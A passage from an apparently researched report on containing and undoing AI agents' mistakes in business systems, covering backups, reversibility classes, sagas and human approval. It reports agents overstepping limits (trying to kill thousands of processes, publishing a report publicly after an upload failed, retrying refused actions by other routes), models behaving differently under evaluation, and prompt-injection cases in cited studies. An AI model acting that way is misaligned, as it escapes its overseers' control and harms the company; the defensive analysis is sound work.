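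Some of the components an agent relies on are easier to rebuild than to restore. Many agents search a company's files through a document index, which stores passages in a form that software can compare by meaning. If staff delete a malicious file but don't update the index, the agent may still find the file's passages there. Staff can instead delete the file and build a new index from the rest. They can reload instructions and approved tool versions from a store that the agent cannot write to. If the latest version of a tool caused the problem, they need the previous one, so the company must have recorded which version the agent used and when.

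Permissions need different treatment, because restoring old ones may be dangerous. If the company revokes the migration token on Tuesday and then restores its cloud configuration from Monday, the token may start working again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, cite a user's report that a single-use token reappeared after a snapshot restore in HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing secrets. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that, when it starts a new agent from a saved copy, checks the saved permissions against the current ones and drops any that have since expired or been revoked. A company without such a system should keep its list of revocations outside the backup and reapply it before reconnecting the agent.

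### Recovery points from the same moment

Even if every copy is clean, the records in the restored systems may not match. Suppose the accounts-payable agent keeps a list of finished invoices, separate from the accounting system. On Tuesday, it prepares a payment to Harrow Paper and marks the invoice as done. On Wednesday, the company has to restore both the list and the accounting system.

| Accounting system restored to | Task list restored to | What happens to Harrow Paper's invoice |
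|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday | The list shows the invoice as done, so nobody prepares the missing payment |
| Wednesday | Monday | The list shows the invoice as new, so the agent prepares a second payment |
| Monday | Monday | The agent processes the invoice again, and the two systems agree |

Commvault calls this a coherence problem. The model registry, memory store, workflow software and identity system each record their own state, but none of those records shows whether the four states are consistent with one another. Commvault sells a product for this problem, but the problem is real. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a smaller version of it in the software that saves an agent's progress. If a failure occurs between an outside action and the saving of that progress, the agent may repeat a payment if the action came first or skip one if the save came first, so changing the order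 doesn't solve the problem.

The system copied least often limits how recent a shared restore point can be. Suppose the company can restore its accounting system to any minute, copies its purchase orders hourly on the hour, and copies the agent's memory nightly at 02:00. Damage begins at 15:20 on Tuesday. Restoring the accounting system alone would lose less than a minute of work, but the latest moment to which all three systems can be restored is 02:00, so the company would lose 13 hours and 20 minutes. If it copied the memory whenever it copied the purchase orders, it would lose only 20 minutes.

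The agent's memory, task list, vendor records and purchase orders constantly refer to one another, so they should be restored together to the same point in time. The archive of old contracts can have its own schedule. Staff should never roll back the logs, because they will need the entries made after the recovery point to work out what the restored systems are missing.

### What backups cannot bring back

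With the migration token, the accounts-payable agent can take 14 consequential actions. Protected backups could reverse 11 of them: editing vendor records and changing or deleting the contents of five systems. They could not reverse sending email, running code that sends data out, or releasing payments. Under the company's original configuration, the agent could take only three consequential actions, and backups could reverse one of them. Recovery therefore helps most when an agent destroys systems, and much less when it causes fraud or leaks, which it can do with ordinary access.

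Restoring a company's payroll records does not remove a copy that someone outside already has. Restoring a ledger may erase the record of a payment, but the bank has still sent the money, and getting it back depends on the bank and the recipient.

A restoration can even create new discrepancies between a company's records and those of outsiders. If a company makes 30 payments a day and has to restore its records from 11 days ago, up to 330 payments will appear on its bank statements but not in its ledger. Suppliers will hold purchase orders that the company no longer has on record, and customers will quote confirmation numbers that its staff cannot find. Someone has to collect the bank statements, sent emails and suppliers' records for those 11 days and enter the missing records. Until then, it is safer to keep the agent disconnected, because it would see hundreds of paid invoices as unpaid.

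Zheng and colleagues showed that a restored agent can repeat a payment. In their simulation, an agent crashed after completing a bank transfer, and its software restored it to a point before the transfer. The agent made the transfer again in all ten trials. It generated a new reference number each time, so the bank's duplicate check did not recognise the second request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several newer systems that record outside actions to prevent such repeats, and finds that all of them still depend on how the outside provider handles an action it has already received.

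Write-once copies also create a legal problem. Ding and colleagues point out that records nobody can alter conflict with a person's right to have their data erased. Locked backups raise the same conflict, because they hold a former customer's details until they expire. A company that restores one has to repeat every erasure it has carried out since the backup was made, so it needs a list of those erasures.

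Snowflake predicts that the most successful companies will give their agents the most autonomy, confident that they can recover. This is reasonable if an agent's worst possible mistake is to corrupt tables that the company can restore, but it is poor advice if the agent can also email those tables to a stranger, because restoring them would not undo the disclosure.

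## The view that agents should be kept to low-risk work under human approval

Restoring a backup cannot undo a sent email or a completed payment, so the most cautious people would not let an agent send emails or make payments on its own. They would give agents work in which mistakes do little harm, and leave consequential actions to people.

The best-known statement of this view is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, and to increase their autonomy in stages. The agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

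A company needs to know less to use this approach than to use the others. If an agent can only read the company's published price list, the worst result is a wrong answer about a price, so the company does not need to know how often planted text fools the model.

### Why the agencies advise caution

The agencies think nobody can yet test agents well enough to rely on the results. Small changes in wording can alter a test's outcome, results vary between scenarios, and tests cover only some of the situations an agent will face at work. Some models also behave differently during an evaluation. The 2026 system cards support the agencies' concern, since a single model's results differed widely between settings.

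Agents are also harder to predict than ordinary software. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, and an agent may combine tools in a sequence nobody foresaw, faster than a person can follow. Even if a company cannot estimate how likely a failure is, it can limit the damage a failure would do.

The agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions first, such as simplifying or dropping a low-value process. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC, one of the six, asks organisations to consider whether they need AI at all. The accounts-payable company could ask its suppliers to submit invoices through a web form. Conventional software could then match each order number and amount, and no outsider's instructions would reach a model. The company might need an agent only for the few suppliers who refuse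 to use the form.

Read strictly, the advice rules out the accounts-payable agent, which reads bank details and prepares payments. But the agencies also recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions and human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and neither would be necessary if every agent did only low-risk work. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary, counts over 100 recommendations and suggests weighing them against business priorities and risk tolerance. Many companies will probably start with low-risk work and treat the other recommendations as conditions for giving agents riskier tasks.

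Proving that work is low-risk can be hard. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for finding the safest security tasks to automate, which often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC said more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

### Widening autonomy in stages

The agencies want organisations to increase access and autonomy progressively, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. They do not name particular stages or set thresholds. The accounts-payable company could use four stages for updating vendor records, with criteria like these:

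| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first | Event that moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Compare suppliers' emails with vendor records and list differences | A map of its reach shows no stray credentials | It opens records outside its task |
| Draft only | Write proposed changes in a separate queue | Its lists agree with the clerk's own checks | A draft contains a serious error |
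| Act with approval | Make each change after the clerk approves it | No serious error in 300 drafts, and the clerk catches planted errors | The clerk approves a planted error |
| Act within limits | Change postal addresses without asking, but never telephone numbers or bank accounts | No serious error in 1,000 changes, and testers cannot get past the limits | A change breaks a limit, or the company replaces the model |

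The number of cases matters because a short clean record is weak evidence. If an agent handles *n* similar cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At ten changes a day, 300 clean drafts take six weeks to collect and are still consistent with an error rate of 1%, or one bad record every ten working days. Collecting 1,000 takes about five months and lowers the upper bound to 0.3%. Even then, a record built on honest emails is very little evidence of how the agent will respond to an attacker, so the last stage also requires testers to attack the limits.

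A company needs to be able to move an agent back a stage quickly. It can do this by withdrawing the credential that the later stage requires, as long as somebody has the authority to decide. The NCSC wants organisations to settle before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

### What an approver needs to see

The third stage depends on the clerk's judgement, and the clerk can judge only what the screen shows. A prompt that says "Update vendor 2217?" gives the clerk almost nothing to check. An approver needs to know the effect of the action, the resource it changes and the destination of any money or data. For the bank-details fraud, a useful screen might read:

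```
Effect        Future payments to Harrow Paper go to a new account
Resource      Harrow Paper's vendor record, bank account field
Destination   Account ending 4471, never used before
History       New account came from an email on Thursday;
              telephone number changed on Monday
```

The last line would reveal the telephone-number fraud. The accounting system should supply these facts, because a compromised agent could misreport them.

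Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed the command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

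In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much approvers benefit from better information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, divided them among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient.

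| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

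Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around their combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also refused 14% of the legitimate ones, which matters more at work than in the experiment, because real attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 were fraudulent and a clerk performed at those rates, the clerk would refuse nearly 190 legitimate requests for every fraud stopped. A real clerk would probably become less suspicious long before refusing that many, and so would miss more frauds.

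Hossain and colleagues also recommend tying each approval to the exact action on the screen and checking again if any detail changes afterwards. Otherwise, a clerk could approve a payment to one account and the agent could send it to another.

### Why volume erodes attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

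Anthropic ran the study to support a product, auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, so the study may exaggerate how careless people are at work. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, an AI company, also identifies approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

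Reviewers of finished code may become less careful over months as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their 11,429 reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

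People also pay less attention when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect, which passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained confident. A payment to a fraudster's account is a silent defect because the accounting system processes it normally, and the problem surfaces only when the real supplier complains.

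A deceptive agent makes the approver's job harder still. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks with compromised agents, such as a recruitment assistant biased by a hidden note in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the attacks, and in some scenarios experts did worse than others. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to verify.

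Approval does stop some overreach when people understand the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts were few and in plain language, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

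Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when overreaching actions were sent to them for approval, they approved two-thirds. A company can make the same mistake by sending every difficult decision to a clerk. If the accounts-payable agent should never delete vendor records, the accounting system should refuse the request without asking anyone.

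The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages may need different kinds of oversight, but the kind should be explicit for each. A clerk could review postal address changes in a daily batch but telephone the supplier about every new bank account. At 33 seconds per decision, 200 requests a day would take the clerk nearly two hours, and ten would take less than six minutes.

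A company can also test its own approvers by planting harmless false requests, much as Anthropic did. If a clerk approves most of them, the company should not rely on that clerk's approval to hold if other controls fail.

### When the valuable work is sensitive

One objection to limiting agents to low-risk work is that such work is often worth little. A company gains more from an agent that processes invoices than from one that answers questions about a price list, but processing invoices requires access to sensitive records.

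Supporters of caution can reply that much of an agent's benefit comes before any step with serious consequences. Suppose a clerk spends six minutes on each invoice, and an agent that only drafts payments cuts this to a minute and a half of checking. The company saves 75% of the clerk's time, and a person still decides whether to approve each payment. Removing the clerk would save only the remaining 25%. Limiting the agent to drafts does little to prevent leaks, though, because the agent still reads the bank details.

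The reply is weaker when the work must be done quickly. An agent that defends a network at night is much less useful if it has to wait for someone to wake up and approve its actions. Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that attackers can use agents more freely than defenders, who must avoid breaking the systems they protect.

Some firms already let agents work on important systems without approving every action. Anthropic reports that Adobe uses auto mode for an agent that builds and checks pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, with engineers reviewing the finished changes. Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic also uses auto mode internally, where its classifier stopped an agent that had tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs.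 The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they do not show what firms typically do. But Adobe and Nuro still have a person review the finished work instead of each step, which resembles the draft-only stage. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, but they are evidently considering them.

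Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In its study, its classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which is too many if a missed command could delete the customer database.

### Agents that the company has not approved

Strict limits may also push staff towards agents that the company doesn't know about. An employee who finds the approved agent too slow might connect a personal one to the work mailbox. That agent would have the employee's access and act under the employee's name. The company would not have worked out what the agent could access, could not revoke that access without also revoking the employee's, and might not find out about the agent until something went wrong.

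People do bypass controls that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. Gusto, another of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Employers may well have approved Claude Code, so this is only indirect evidence about staff who bring in their own tools.

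The best reply is to make the approved agent easier to use without giving it more power. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can work without asking for permission because it cannot reach anything dangerous. Configuring a sandbox takes effort because someone has to set up each new capability. A company could also offer a read-only agent quickly and tell staff what evidence it would need before giving the agent more access.

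A ban on unapproved agents is harder to enforce. A registry of approved agents does not help if an employee gives an unapproved agent their password, because the agent then logs in as that employee. Limits inside the receiving system, such as a daily cap on payments, would still apply.

### Tasks that become riskier as they run

Companies usually classify a task by risk before it starts, but the risk can change along the way. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent tried to upload a report to a company drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Most companies would classify saving a report internally as low-risk, but not publishing it.

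Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked but stayed inside the permitted workspace. Agents also look for another way after someone refuses a request. An approver who blocks one action may therefore see a different version of it a few minutes later, and has to recognise that it would have the same result.

The agencies anticipate this problem and want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk activities on its own. The simplest way for a company to do this is to restrict the agent's actions as well as its task. If the reporting agent had been able to write only to the company drive, its only option after the failed upload would have been to ask for help.

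In Hossain and colleagues' scenario, the agent was allowed to read the invoices and to email the auditor, so restrictions on single actions would not catch the invoice file. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the combined effect with the user's original restrictions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

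The monitor could also warn a human approver, but not about violations the monitor had missed. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the researchers' improved screen and the same number with an ordinary log. For the auditor's report, the company would not need to rely on the monitor or the approver if the accounting system calculated the totals and the agent could access only those.

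## Whether an agent's actions can be undone

People who must approve every action an agent takes become careless, and the agent has to wait for them. A company could avoid both problems by letting the agent act first and having staff check the results, as long as they can reverse its mistakes. Agents can have much more freedom if most of their actions are reversible, but the company still has to control harmful, irreversible actions before they happen.

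*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure" for voiding an agent's actions, such as mistaken financial transactions, including a way for people to request a reversal. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It says rollback procedures need testing, and that developers should identify the effects nobody can reverse, and control them more strictly, before they switch on a new version of an agent. The two positions are compatible in principle, so much depends on which actions can be undone and which can't.

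### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- **No effect:** the action only reads, as when the agent queries a database. Zhai and colleagues call this class "idempotent", although the word usually means that repeating an action changes nothing further.
- **Exactly reversible:** another action restores the previous state, as deleting a new file does.
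- **Compensable:** nothing restores the previous state, but a compensating action leads to an acceptable one. The agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible:** no compensating action exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

A theory from April 2026 concerns users who change their instructions while an agent is working, but it applies equally to mistakes. Reading causes no loss, and an exactly reversible action usually causes little. A compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions always causes some loss, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to meet those instructions fully. A better model cannot reduce these losses afterwards, because they depend on what the agent has already done. A company can reduce them in advance by adding a cancellation function to a tool or by moving irreversible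 steps to the end of a task.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for each task:

> reversibility ratio = (tools with no effect + exactly reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

The ratio is easy to calculate but can be misleading. An agent with six tools for reading, one for editing drafts and one for paying suppliers has a ratio of 7/8, or 0.875. Removing four of the reading tools lowers it to 0.75, although payments are no harder to reverse than before. The ratio also doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm each can do.

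To test the theory, the researchers ran an agent built on DeepSeek-V3, an older model, through simulated tasks such as planning an event. Partway through, the user changed an instruction in a way that contradicted something the agent had already done, such as switching an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out the proposal. The researchers' method returned to the point just before the earliest conflicting action, compensated for that action and made a new plan from there. A judging model gave the results 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for starting again, a difference that could be due to chance. But the method threw away only 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

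The experiment supports the claim that changes harm the result less when every tool is reversible, but it doesn't show a steady relationship between the ratio of reversible tools and the quality of the result. When every tool was reversible, the method scored 0.19 points below an agent that had known about the change from the start. At a ratio of 0.25, the paper's text gives the gap as 0.87 points, but the scores in its own table imply 0.44. The largest gap in that table is 0.77, at a ratio of 0.75.

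### Classifying 536 real tools

In November, Waghmare and Sufi published a more practical scheme in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). The scheme has five levels, each with a suggested rule for when the agent may act.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact previous state | Act, then notify |
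| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

The extra level separates reversals the agent could carry out itself from those that need somebody else's help. A change counts as R1 only if somebody recorded the previous state in full, whoever is acting already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Keeping old bank details in an audit log meets the first condition but may not meet the others.

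The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting the stored message does not make the recipient forget it. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date but not a payroll leak, so the class depends on the message's content as well as the tool that sent it.

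Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In their draft labels, 333 tools have no effect, 31 are restorable, 18 are compensable, 39 are hard to recover and 115 are irreversible. About 68% of the tools either change nothing or are exactly restorable, which favours giving agents freedom. But of the 203 tools that change something, only 15% are exactly restorable and 57% are irreversible, which supports the other side of the dispute. These figures don't account for how often agents use each tool.

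MCP already lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only, destructive or able to affect the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. These classes differed from their draft labels for 118 tools, and were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. One reason is that MCP has no mark for compensable actions. An agent relying on the marks would act without asking for 20 tools where the draft labels require it to ask, and would ask unnecessarily for another 41.

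The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 completed ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Of the 31 tools that the draft called exactly restorable, he kept one in that class. Some of these differences reflect different assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi do not present the review as independent agreement or as a measure of accuracy, and they say their evidence does not show that the scheme reduces harm in real use. Still, a company should be most suspicious of the label that gives an agent the most freedom to make changes.

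The scheme also did not reduce the number of interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied it to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before every change. Saving a copy of certain files before the agent edited them would have removed one of those requests. But in 29 recorded attacks, the scheme would have paused the relevant action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treated retrieving a web page as a possible leak.

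### Returning to a checkpoint

The most direct way to reverse an agent's work is to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's context and environment at a particular step. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what went wrong. The system restores the files and the conversation to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

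They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks completed rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of tasks, the share rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The team also started recovery attempts from 50 points at which an agent had repeatedly failed. Agents that could go back completed 30% of these tasks, compared with 8% for those that could only continue.

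In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images while leaving six deliberately malformed files unchanged. An agent without checkpoints ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. It made new malformed files that the library also rejected. These would have been adequate compensation for some purposes, but their contents did not match the originals, so the agent failed the task. An agent with checkpoints made the same mistake, went back to the point just before it, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

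Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When Zhuang and colleagues returned the agent's conversation to an earlier point but left the files as they were, the agent completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% without any rewinding. The rewound conversation no longer had a record of changes that were still in the files.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. In the tests, the agent was also told which requirement it had failed each time it submitted its work, and companies rarely have a checker that thorough. The improvement therefore shows how much reversal helps once somebody has noticed a mistake, in work that consists almost entirely of files.

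An agent that returns to an earlier state also needs to remember the right things from the attempt it abandoned. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a separate reviewing model to decide whether to go back, then keep the attempt's general lessons and remove its claims about the current state. This raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks. Business systems make this harder because some of what happened in the abandoned attempt, such as a completed payment, is still true, and the agent must remember it.

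Restoring an earlier checkpoint can also revive permissions that have since been revoked, and *Safe to Resume?* concludes that even a correctly restored checkpoint does not guarantee a secure recovery. Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse effects outside the agent, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines rollback as returning to a checkpoint and taking compensating actions for every outside effect since then. It considers rollback the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent because each connected system has to offer those compensating actions.

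### Compensating in reverse order

The saga is the standard way to organise compensating actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it in 1987 for database jobs too long to run as a single all-or-nothing transaction. A saga divides the job into steps, each with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Other people can see and use the results of each step before the whole job is finished, so a saga can correct those results afterwards but cannot undo what people have already seen or done because of them.

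*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that adapt this idea to agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, splits a repair into small transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. It keeps or reverses each transaction according to a single measure of severity, and a dedicated "Undo Agent" works back through a list of the actions taken. Kang and colleagues object that nobody can inspect the recovery path in either system until the agent has acted.

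The POLAR system looks for a way to undo a change before the agent makes it. It uses a hand-written list of which actions reverse which others to assemble a sequence that would undo the change. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a compensating action loses points for costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible action scores zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80. POLAR never runs the sequence, so a high score shows only that the reversal should work.

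The researchers compared POLAR against two alternatives, using no safeguard and using a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach. They tested six models, most of them small, on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the saga version did so in 7. Weak models gained most on airline work. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 0.291 alone, 0.403 with the saga version and 0.473 with POLAR. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model on those tasks, did worse with either safeguard, falling from 0.660 to 0.572 and 0.541.

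POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges at the shop, which customers are entitled to request. A further test makes it doubtful that the airline gains came from knowing which actions are reversible. In that test, POLAR accepted only exact reversals. The airline list had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet it still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from changing bookings. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm avoided. The saga version was an adaptation, so its results do not apply to SagaLLM itself.

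### Holding changes back until somebody checks them

Staging avoids the need to undo anything, because the agent works on a copy and nothing takes effect until a person or an automatic check accepts the result. Programmers already do this when they make changes on a branch, a separate line of development, and merge it into the main one only after tests and a review. The accounts-payable agent also stages its payments, since it prepares them and the clerk releases them.

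Rejecting a staged change before it goes live wastes only the work that went into it. Staging also lets a reviewer see the combined effect of 40 edits instead of approving them one at a time. But if the reviewer accepts each batch without reading it, staging only delays the changes.

The live records may change before the agent's copy replaces them. Suppose a clerk corrects a supplier's address in the live system while the agent is tidying a copy of the vendor records. Replacing the live records with the copy would erase the clerk's correction, so the company has to merge the two sets of changes and have a person resolve any conflicts. Some work can't be finished on a copy because the next step depends on an answer from outside. For example, an agent can draft an email to a supplier, but the supplier can't reply until it is sent.

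### A vendor payment in five steps

Suppose the company now lets the agent deal with new suppliers from start to finish, including releasing payments. The agent creates a record for Northgate Packaging and then changes the bank details because a fraudster asks it to by email. It pays a $6,000 invoice, emails a payment notice and updates the ledger.

| Step | Class | Compensating action | Where reversal fails |
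|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the vendor | Exactly reversible until other records refer to it, then compensable | Delete the record, or mark it inactive | Deleting it leaves a payment with no vendor |
| 2. Change the bank details | Exactly reversible if the system kept the old account number | Write the old number back | The payment has already gone to the new account |
| 3. Pay | Reversible until the bank sends the money, irreversible once it settles | Ask the bank and the recipient to return the money | The fraudster keeps it |
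| 4. Send the notice | Compensable, unless it disclosed something confidential | Send a correction | The recipient has already read it |
| 5. Update the ledger | Compensable | Post a second entry that offsets the first | The ledger shows money that has not come back |

If each step has its own tool and the payment has settled, Zhai and colleagues' ratio is 2/5, or 0.4, counting the first two tools as exactly reversible. Adding five read-only tools would raise the ratio to 0.7 without making the $6,000 any easier to recover. A safeguard like POLAR would score the payment at zero and block it, but it would also block every legitimate payment.

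Suppose the company discovers the fraud and runs the saga backwards without checking whether each step works. It offsets the ledger entry, so the ledger shows the $6,000 back in the bank. It sends a correction, then asks for the money back and gets no reply. It then restores the old bank details and deletes the vendor. The company is still $6,000 short and still owes Northgate $6,000 for the real invoice. Its ledger overstates its bank balance by $6,000, and the company has deleted the record that linked the payment to a supplier.

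A better procedure would stop as soon as a compensating action fails and pass the case to a person. Someone in the finance team would keep the vendor record, restore the debt to Northgate, and enter the lost $6,000 separately as money the company is trying to recover. Each compensating action therefore needs a test of whether it succeeded and a plan for what to do if it fails.

Changing the order of the steps helps more than any of this. The agent could create the vendor, enter the bank details and draft the ledger entry, then wait for the clerk to confirm the account by telephone before it pays, sends the notice and posts the entry. If the clerk finds the fraud at that point, the agent corrects one field and nobody has lost any money. The payment is still irreversible, so it needs approval, but an error in any earlier step is now easy to fix.

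### Undoing one change and keeping later work

Staff often discover a mistake after others have used or changed the affected records. Suppose nobody notices the false account number for a week. In that time, a clerk corrects Northgate's postal address, another agent uses the supplier's unpaid invoices in a cash forecast, and the accounts-payable agent prepares a second payment of $2,500. Restoring the whole database to the previous Monday would remove the false number but also the clerk's correction.

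Waghmare and Sufi used small files and databases to test ways of undoing an agent's changes. They had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by somebody else, and then tried three methods of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the version saved before the agent's edit, which erased the later edit every time. The second restored that version only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did, so it preserved the later edit but left the agent's mistake in place. The third compared the original file, the agent's version and the current one. When the two edits were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the other. When they were on the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

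Even an ordinary undo command can remove someone else's work. In one test, an agent saved a change to a code repository, and then a contributor saved another. The usual undo command removed the contributor's change from the branch and left the agent's. In another test, an agent created a database table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also erased the row. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a success.

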